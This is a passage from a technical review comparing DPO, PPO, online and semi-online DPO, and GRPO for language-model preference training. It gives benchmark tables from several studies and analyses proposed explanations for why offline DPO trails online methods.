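Iterative DPO scored below SFT at every model size and difficulty level. PPO did not improve on SFT at 7B, but it beat it by 2.4 points at 13B and 6.9 at 34B. One possible reason is that a stronger model writes correct programs more often, so PPO has more successes to reinforce. A comparison on the 7B model alone would have suggested that neither method was worth using for code.

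The measure on CodeContests was 10@1k, which allows ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,000 programs. AlphaCode, an earlier DeepMind system, has a clustering step that groups programs that behave alike to avoid submitting near-duplicates.

| Model | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 41B | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| AlphaCode 41B with clustering | 21.0% | 16.4% |
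| CodeLlama-34B, SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| CodeLlama-34B, DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B, iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| CodeLlama-34B, PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

The PPO model set a new record on the test set, solving about 37 of the 165 problems, compared with 25 for SFT and 27 for AlphaCode with clustering. It used only Python, while AlphaCode could also use C++. PPO's lead over SFT is about 1.7 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more precise, but the paper reports only totals. The evidence for PPO's improvement at 34B is much stronger on APPS, which has thousands of test problems.

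DPO's score of zero reflects a collapse. Xu and colleagues observed that after one epoch the model produced many meaningless pieces of code. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, written by programmers rather than by the model. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is strongest with such pairs, because the model already assigns the rejected response a low probability. The collapse fits that explanation, but Xu and colleagues didn't track probabilities during this run, so too high a learning rate could also have caused it.

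### How equal the programming tests were

Test cases determine which programs are correct, so the labels for code are nearly perfect. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO does badly on code even with these labels. However, PPO had several advantages in these experiments besides its algorithm.

On APPS, iterative DPO began by sampling five programs per problem. If none was correct, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. This probably happened often, since the 34B SFT model solves only 14.6% of test problems within five attempts. The model may do better on the training problems, whose solutions it saw during SFT, but many pairs would still have combined a dataset solution with an incorrect program from the model. Yan and colleagues trained a 13B model on the same kind of pairs in mathematics, and it performed worse than before the training.

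PPO also trained for longer on programming, with 16 epochs compared with one for DPO. If each epoch visited every problem once, PPO training would have tested 16 new programs per problem, all from recent versions of the policy. The researchers stopped DPO after one epoch because its performance was getting worse, so more of the same training would not have helped, but a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint might have. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They don't describe doing this for DPO, although they tried several batch sizes and reported the best result.

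The experiments also varied $\beta$ for both methods. In this table, the dialogue results are OpenAssistant rewards, and the APPS results are averages for the 13B model.

| Task and method | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| APPS, DPO | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| APPS, PPO | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |

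The APPS figure for DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ matches the iterative DPO average, so the programming results listed for DPO probably come from iterative DPO. PPO leads in every column. DPO stays below the SFT model's 12.7% on APPS at every setting, so the choice of $\beta$ within this range doesn't explain its failure on code. On dialogue, PPO's lead shrinks from 0.107 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 0.032 at $\beta = 0.2$, mainly because the stronger penalty lowers PPO's score.

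The range may have been too narrow for DPO. When Ivison and colleagues tested values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, DPO worked best at 0.01, five times smaller than the lowest value in the table. They also used half the learning rate and trained for three epochs, compared with two in Xu and colleagues' dialogue runs. DPO's dialogue score barely changes between 0.05 and 0.1, which gives little reason to expect a large improvement at 0.01, but the experiment does not rule it out.

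### The same preference data on eleven benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues ran a broader comparison and tuned the methods more evenly. Starting from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, they trained models with both PPO and DPO on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. They tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

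The table shows each method's average over the six categories, followed by PPO's lead in four of them. The model averaged 56.8 before preference training.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
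| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean lead | | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets. Ivison and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, and a paired t-test on the five averages gives a p-value of about 0.04. The lead is small, though. Changing the dataset moved DPO's average by up to 6.3 points, nine times as much as changing the algorithm did.

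Coding is the only category in which PPO led on every dataset. PPO always improved on the SFT model's coding score, while DPO fell below it on three of the five datasets. This supports the programming results of Xu and colleagues in a setting where PPO used a learned reward model instead of test cases.

The other leads depend heavily on particular datasets. PPO's advantage in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers. Training on that data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO on average. Nectar accounts for much of PPO's disadvantage in truthfulness and most of its lead in reasoning.

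Instruction-following scores were nearly level overall, with a mean difference of 0.1, but PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, one of the tests in that category. On HH-RLHF, PPO's overall lead was only 0.1, although Xu and colleagues had found a clear lead in reward score. These results are compatible because a dialogue reward model measures something different from a set of tests that includes coding and factual questions.

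The PPO runs behind these results used a batch size of 64, which Xu and colleagues warn against. However, the runs used normalised advantages and trained mainly for chat, where larger batches made no measurable difference in Xu and colleagues' ablation. Training PPO for more than one epoch brought no improvement and sometimes caused a complete collapse.

In a further test with Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO averaged 64.9, or 65.8 with a much larger reward model. (One sentence in the paper states that DPO did better, but the paper's results show the opposite.) But when Ivison and colleagues replaced some of the training prompts with extra mathematics and coding prompts, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

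PPO's small improvement over DPO required much more computation. Training a 13B model on UltraFeedback took PPO three days on a 256-core pod of Google's TPU v3 chips, after about 10 hours of reward-model training. DPO took nine hours, so even if it used as many chips, PPO needed about nine times as much computing time in total. PPO spent over 95% of its training time generating responses. Generating them in larger batches cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12, but also lowered its average score from 61.7 to 61.1, a drop nearly as large as PPO's mean lead over DPO.

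### Semi-online DPO and GRPO

These comparisons leave open whether PPO's advantage comes from its objective or from fresh samples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by keeping the DPO loss and changing only $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the response-writing model to the latest version. Online DPO updates it every step ($s = 1$), offline DPO never updates it, and "semi-online" DPO uses values in between.

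The study compared these versions with GRPO, the online method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For chat, an existing reward model scored responses to 1,000 prompts from real users, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

The mathematics columns give accuracy on Math500 and on problems held out from NuminaMath, the training dataset. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates judged by GPT-4, and the Arena-Hard scores are judged by GPT-4o.

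| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

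Offline DPO trailed every other method. Responses from a different model or worse labels can't explain the gap, because the starting model generated offline DPO's training responses and the same checker or reward model labelled them. On Math500, offline DPO still achieved over half of online DPO's improvement. The rest depended on sampling new responses during training, but updating the model that generated them every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step.

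Online DPO and GRPO scored within the margin of error of each other on mathematics. On chat, online DPO led by eight points on AlpacaEval 2, while GRPO led by four on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform comparably, which weakens the idea that the DPO loss itself prevents a model from matching one trained with reinforcement learning.

The chat scores may overstate the improvement in general quality. The online DPO model trained only on chat fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500, and its responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Training on mathematics and chat together raised the Math500 score to 57.3% and gave better chat scores than training on chat alone.

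These results differ sharply from those on APPS, where iterative DPO made programming worse even though its samples were labelled using test cases. When no sampled response was correct, Xu and colleagues added a solution from the dataset, but Lanchantin and colleagues skipped the prompt, so both responses in each of their pairs came from the model being trained. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the probability of chosen responses did not fall substantially, and that adding an SFT term to keep it from falling brought no benefit. The studies also differ in base model, task and number of updates, so how the pairs were built is only a plausible explanation for the contrast.

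Online DPO still needed careful settings. On chat, $s = 100$ was too unstable to use. On mathematics, runs with a fixed reference policy were prone to sharp drops in response length, which lowered the reward. Updating the reference along with the model that generated the responses helped to prevent this. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw training diverge suddenly and reduced the problem by changing an optimiser setting.

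DPO needs less memory per training step than GRPO because it updates the model on two responses instead of a whole group. The semi-online version can also generate many responses in parallel while training continues. The paper gives no measurements of the time saved, so its evidence for greater efficiency is weaker than its evidence on quality.

Other recent comparisons find larger gaps between online and offline methods. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), an online method called SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The ranking of algorithms also changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so results at one size may not hold at another, as the APPS results also suggest. In *BiasGRPO* (2026), which trained models to reduce social bias, GRPO did best on every benchmark. DPO improved smoothly but plateaued early. PPO was less stable,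 which *BiasGRPO* attributes to errors in PPO's value model.

Fresh samples can also leave most of the gap in place. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct answers. Three rounds of fine-tuning, each with new samples, scored 3.2 percentage points higher than one round, but GRPO scored another 7.7 points higher. Resampling therefore closed about 30% of GRPO's lead over one round, though this estimate is uncertain because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO also learned from incorrect answers, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, and used a higher learning rate. Semi-online DPO learns from incorrect answers too, which may be one reason it came much closer to GRPO.

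### Offline DPO for a research agent

The case for offline training is strongest when generating new samples takes a lot of resources. A research agent, for example, searches the web many times before it answers a question, and online reinforcement learning repeats those searches throughout training. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent using only SFT and offline DPO.

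They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 records of successful research by stronger models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each new task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave up to four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The DPO data therefore came from the model's own attempts, as in the first round of iterative DPO.

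The table compares the agent, before and after DPO, with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. Each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly on one of six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
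| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score by between 1.0 and 3.9 points, and the finished agent beat WebExplorer on three of the six benchmarks. But SFT had already brought the agent most of the way to its final scores, so the results are better evidence of the quality of the 33,000 examples than of DPO's effect. Zhou and colleagues report that all their improvements over the baselines are statistically significant. That is hard to reconcile with GAIA, where DPO's gain amounts to four of the 103 text questions. Even if DPO caused no new errors, a sign test on four questions would give a p-value of 0.125.

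The two agents also had different SFT data, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to offline or online training alone. In the same results, reinforcement learning raised the score of a larger agent, WebSailor-v2, from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH and from 24.4 to 35.3 on BrowseComp, far more than OffSeeker gained from DPO. For another agent, DeepDive-9B, it changed the same two scores by less than a point. OffSeeker's results show that a small agent can be competitive without online training, but they don't rule out a large gain from adding it.

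Zhou and colleagues measured about \$350 in search fees for 50 steps of GRPO on an 8B agent, with each step taking 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that WebExplorer's reinforcement learning cost over \$2,900 in search fees and put their own fees at zero, but the zero excludes the searches needed to create their training data. At their assumed rate of 15 searches per attempt and \$1 per 1,000 searches, the 33,000 SFT examples and at least 21,000 attempts behind the DPO pairs would cost about \$800. That is still less than their estimate for WebExplorer, and other developers can reuse the published data without paying for the searches again.

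### DPO followed by reinforcement learning

Recent open models often use both methods in sequence, which makes the choice between them less stark. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two model families with published training recipes, are trained with SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

*Olmo 3* (2025) tested whether DPO is useful when reinforcement learning follows. The researchers trained the 7B model with 1,000 steps of RLVR, starting either directly after SFT or after SFT and DPO. Using all three stages gave the best overall result, an average of 74.1 on ten benchmarks. A model trained with only SFT and DPO averaged 72.9 in a separate comparison in the report, which suggests that RLVR added about one point. The DPO model did better than the SFT model on some tests that reinforcement learning did not improve,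 such as AlpacaEval, and it kept that advantage throughout RLVR.

The preference pairs for Olmo 3 come largely from other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. A GPT model labeled another 125,000 pairs. DPO can therefore be useful without on-policy data, at least when the chosen responses come from a strong model and another training stage follows.

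But DPO also changed behaviour that the preference pairs did not appear to be about. Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and the increase persisted through RLVR. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on the pairs from a large and a small Qwen model. A later round of reinforcement learning can thus improve a DPO model's benchmark scores without correcting DPO's side effects, particularly if it rewards only correct answers.

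## Other explanations of the gap

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's disadvantage to responses that the preference data do not cover. Other researchers have proposed causes that could remain even with complete coverage, such as a policy network that cannot represent the best policy, or a reward that is easier to learn than a policy. Several causes can act at once, so the most useful experiments are those where the explanations predict different results.

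### Separating the samples from the loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested five explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Their main comparison used the same loss for both, IPO (the squared-error variant of DPO). Offline runs trained on responses from a fixed dataset, while online runs trained on responses sampled from the current policy and labelled by a preference model trained on that same dataset.

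Tang and colleagues used a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It relabelled four public datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations) and evaluated the trained policies. In most experiments, the policies and the online labeller had 770 million parameters each. They compared policies at the same reverse KL from the SFT model, which they used as a measure of how much optimisation each policy had undergone.

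Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Both eventually over-optimised. Better tuning of the online runs can't explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs.

### Coverage and the order of samples

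To test whether coverage explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and reused them as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, since the starting model and every update are the same. The same pairs in shuffled order cover the same responses, but training on them was little better than training on the original offline data. Performance fell only when shuffling changed the order a lot.

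The timing of the samples therefore matters as well as their variety. Early in a shuffled run, the policy trains on responses from late in the online run, which it would rarely write at that stage. Near the end, it trains on responses from the start of the online run, which it may no longer write.

This is good evidence against the idea that offline data merely lack variety, but weaker evidence against the mechanism that Xu and colleagues describe. A policy trained on shuffled pairs develops differently from the online policy and can still shift probability to kinds of response that the saved data lack. An online policy can do this too, but those responses then appear in its next batch and receive labels. Separating the two accounts would require measuring how much probability the shuffled run gave to such responses, which Tang and colleagues did not report.

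Coverage also explained more of the gap in some settings than in others. On the Chatbot Arena data, the shuffled run performed almost as well as the online one. With larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, the difference between shuffled and online training shrank on two of three tasks.

### Data quality and closeness to the starting policy

Offline datasets might also hold DPO back because weak models wrote the responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the final policies of their online runs, which had high win rates, to write both responses in each pair. The golden model labelled the pairs. Offline training on this data improved only slightly on the SFT model and stayed far below the policy that wrote the data.

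Further datasets separated the effect of response quality from that of closeness to the starting policy. In one, the two responses came from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 training steps. They differed greatly in quality, but this did not help much. Offline training worked better when the SFT model wrote one response and the 800-step policy the other. The original dataset was also hard to beat, and it was close to the starting policy because the SFT stage had trained on both responses in every pair.

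Tang and colleagues suggest that data near the starting policy allow at least one sound step of improvement, much like the first stage of an online run. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe also keeps the preference data close to the reference policy. But closeness is not enough, because Razin and colleagues' safety models were trained on pairs they had generated themselves and still refused less often afterward.

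### Classification accuracy, loss type and model size

An offline policy is also a classifier, because its implicit reward ranks the two responses in a pair. The separate preference models ranked better, with training accuracy of 70% to 90%, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline runs, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate. If poor ranking caused poor writing, the policies that ranked best should also have won most often.

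Online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked the dataset's pairs correctly only about half the time and ranked their own samples no significantly better than chance. A policy's ability to classify a fixed dataset is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its responses. The accuracy of a separate labeller on new responses may still matter, because its labels determine which of the policy's samples become more likely.

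Tang and colleagues tested whether the contrast between chosen and rejected responses caused the gap by dropping the rejected response and running SFT on the preferred one of each pair. Online training still did better except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training was as good or slightly better. With this simpler loss, training on shuffled online data matched online training, so coverage explained the gap well. This suggests that the order of samples matters more when the loss also lowers the probability of rejected responses.

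Finally, the gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank only slowly as policies got larger. These experiments used T5 models, an older family than the ones in most DPO studies. They are evidence that fresh samples matter, but they did not include PPO, so they do not show whether PPO has a further advantage over online preference losses.

### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

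DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to represent the policy that corresponds to the true reward. In that case, DPO fits the labels as closely as the network can, and the pairs that appear most often influence that fit most.

In the three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, this makes the policy worse. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy being trained has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of A relative to C therefore also lowers the probability of B, the best response.

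Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. A beats C, so DPO increases $\theta$ until the implicit reward gap between them is 1, which gives $\theta \approx 1$ at $\beta = 1$. RLHF with an accurate reward model instead gives $\theta \approx -1$ because B has a high reward.

| Policy | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
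| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| RLHF | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

Changing the mix of comparisons would help DPO here, because if most pairs compared A with B, it would move $\theta$ in the right direction. More data with the same mix would not help, and neither would broader coverage, since the reference model already gives every response a reasonable probability. An experiment could distinguish this cause from poor coverage by keeping the set of responses fixed and varying only how often each pair appears.

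The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty steers the offsets towards patterns that would not change the RLHF optimum, at least for policies near the reference. The offsets can then account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent.

On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly before preference training. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. With training pairs from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO's gains are large, but its individual offsets could also absorb noisy labels and so reduce overfitting. The comparison did not include RLHF, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between RLHF and DPO comes from limited policies. The theory behind AuxDPO also assumes a large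 $\beta$, while developers often use 0.1 or less.

### Which model has the limitation

A reward model can also be too limited, and DPO may then do better than PPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods with unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, and judged each final policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward.

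| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards but not the true one, RLHF and offline DPO again perform equally. Online DPO can then beat both, because fresh samples focus the policy's limited capacity on responses it currently produces. But Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can't, and there online DPO remains worse than RLHF even with a specially designed sampling method.

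They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with another model supplying the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was limited. It also did worse when both were limited, which they attribute to the weak reward model.

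The results match the theory, but the experiments handicapped the models deliberately and severely. In ordinary training, nobody knows which model is more limited. Shi and colleagues cite the PPO results of Xu and colleagues on SafeRLHF and APPS as examples of RLHF with a perfect reward. That description fits APPS, where test cases checked the programs, better than SafeRLHF, where PPO used a learned reward model.

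Results from larger models give the theory only mixed support. If a limited policy were the main problem, online DPO could still trail reinforcement learning when both had accurate rewards. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, online DPO did about as well as GRPO when the same program checked both methods' answers. But Ivison and colleagues improved PPO's average score by using a much larger reward model, as the theory would predict if the original reward model was limiting performance.

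### Rewards that are easier to learn than policies

Even a policy that can represent the optimum may need more data to learn it. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy assigns a probability to each token before the rest of the response is generated. Its probability for the first token must therefore reflect how good the responses that begin with that token tend to be.

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is either A or B and earns no reward. The second earns a reward of 1 if it is good and 0 otherwise. Under the reference policy, a good second token follows A 50% of the time and B 10% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's odds of choosing A over B are about five times the reference policy's. The reward model needs to learn only that the second token matters, while DPO must also learn how the two tokens are related under the reference policy.

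Shi and colleagues turned this into a bound on the amount of data needed. In their two-token task, the unknown part of the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted to use few features has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the second expression is about 2.9 times the first, ignoring constants.

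This advantage holds for an estimator that directly limits the number of features, which usually takes too much computation. A practical alternative has a weaker guarantee of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. When $n$ is as large as $d^2$, this bound is above DPO's, so the theorem does not show that the alternative is better than DPO. Developers also do not normally train reward models to use few features. The GPT-2 experiment is stronger evidence. In it, ordinary reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward as the training set shrank from 9,000 samples to 1,000.

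Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, reached a similar explanation by asking why PPO can outperform DPO when a reward model trained on preference pairs cannot contain more information about human preferences than the pairs do, and samples from the policy add none. They proved that exact RLHF and exact DPO give the same result, regardless of how many pairs there are or what they cover, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and the best policy is among those available.

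"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" proposes that RLHF does better than DPO in practice when judging a response is easier than writing one, as checking a solved sudoku is easier than solving it. Under this hypothesis, training finds a fairly simple reward function, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. RLHF could have this advantage even when the reward model and the policy have the same architecture.

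To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both online and offline runs. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as offline DPO, trained on the same pairs, and had one extra linear layer. They report evidence against explanations that rely solely on better regularisation, easier optimisation with fresh samples, or wider data for the reward model. They found the most support for the explanation that judging summaries is easier than writing them, though they accept that the other factors are hard to rule out.

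Their hypothesis predicts that RLHF loses its advantage on tasks where writing a good response is no harder than recognising one. If poor coverage explains the gap instead, the advantage should remain on these tasks, provided the preference data leave out equally important responses there and on tasks where writing is harder.

### How well the two rewards generalise

If a separate reward model learns a simpler rule, it should also judge unfamiliar responses better. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared separate reward models with DPO's implicit reward. They trained Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset, then tested how often each reward ranked the preferred response higher on familiar and unfamiliar data.

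On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model won 52% of its comparisons with the implicit reward, so neither had a clear advantage. On other datasets, the explicit model won over 90%. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. It also did worse when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, or only the models that wrote the responses.

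They then used each reward to label fresh samples for two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B. Offline DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Iterative DPO raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but to only 11.1% with the implicit reward. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DP3O, found the same ordering with Pythia models.

These findings complement the coverage explanation. RLHF has no advantage if its reward model makes the same errors as the DPO policy on responses outside the preference data, but Lin and colleagues provide evidence that a separate reward model makes such errors less often. In the online runs of Tang and colleagues, however, the preference model still became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data.

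The results on ranking are compatible because the studies tested different things. Tang and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy at ranking old pairs did not predict the quality of the responses it generated. Lin and colleagues tested accuracy on new responses and used the rewards to label responses, which is closer to how PPO uses a reward model.

### A reference policy that favours the rejected response

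Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, put the blame on the reference policy. They claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF if and only if every preference pair satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the true reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The condition comes from the formula for the RLHF optimum, which adds $\Delta r/\beta$ to the reference policy's log-ratio. If the condition fails, the optimal policy still makes the rejected response at least as likely as the chosen one. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO implicitly assumes the opposite.

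With $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta r = 0.2$ and a reference log-ratio of −3, the condition fails because it requires a log-ratio above −2. The reference makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. At the RLHF optimum the log-ratio is $-3 + 0.2/0.1 = -1$, so the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also leaves the rejected response more likely in such cases, and regard this as the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

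The same policy minimises the DPO loss when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. With a reward gap of 0.2, the better response wins only 55% of comparisons. DPO predicts this win rate only when the policy's log-ratio is −1. The table compares the loss for these labels with the loss when the better response wins every time.

| Policy's log-ratio | Predicted win rate | Loss, 55% labels | Loss, one-way labels |
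|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (reference) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −1 (RLHF optimum) | 55% | 0.688 | 0.598 |
| 0 | 57% | 0.689 | 0.554 |
| 7 | 73% | 0.763 | 0.313 |

With one-way labels, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio rises, so the RLHF optimum for $\Delta r = 0.2$ no longer minimises the loss. The claim that DPO has a different objective seems to depend on this case, because Yang and colleagues describe DPO as always increasing the policy's advantage over the reference. But a separate reward model trained on one-way labels would also learn an ever larger reward gap, and the RLHF optimum would move with it. The disagreement then comes from comparing DPO trained on one set of labels with RLHF using a reward that doesn't match those labels.

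The first proposition of Shi and colleagues also conflicts with the "only if" part of the claim. It shows that RLHF and DPO perform equally when their models can represent the true reward and the optimal policy, whether or not the reference policy favours the chosen response.

Yang and colleagues add that DPO's gradient can become too weak to correct a bad reference model. In the example, training would not stall, because the weight on the pair falls only from one half to 0.43 by the time the two responses become equally likely. But long responses can have a log-ratio of −50, and the weight at that point would then be only 0.007, so slow correction is a realistic concern for such pairs.

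A poor reference is a problem for both methods, so it would explain a gap between them only if PPO overcame it more easily. PPO with a moving reference might do so. Iterative DPO with resets would too, since two exact rounds with the same reward would move the example's log-ratio from −3 to −1 and then to 1. Comparing the methods with the reference fixed for both could test this explanation. Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a constraint that favours the chosen response. They report state-of-the-art results, but the constraint changes the RLHF objective, so the results don't show that ordinary RLHF would have avoided the problem.

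### A penalty on the wrong responses

DPO might also fall behind because its built-in restraint applies to the wrong samples. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start by approximating the loss near the reference policy. Let $\rho$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For DPO,

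$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The middle term rewards a larger gap between the responses, and the squared term limits that gap. If the current policy generates the responses, the squared term's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse KL penalty. If the reference policy generated them, this holds only while the two policies are close. When they are further apart, the squared term can lower the probability of both responses in the pair, which increases the probability of others.

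In the earlier three-response example, $\rho^2$ on the fixed pair is 1.21 for both the near and far policies. Averaged over pairs of independent samples from each policy, it is 0.51 for the near policy and 3.03 for the far one, so the far policy's greater drift shows up only in the fresh samples.

Nguyen and colleagues try to get the same effect without fresh samples by importance sampling, which reweights old samples to imitate a new distribution. They multiply the loss on each pair by

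$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

and cap the weight to stop a few pairs from dominating. (The printed formula takes a maximum where a cap requires a minimum.) Without the cap, and if both policies can produce the same responses, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the online DPO loss.

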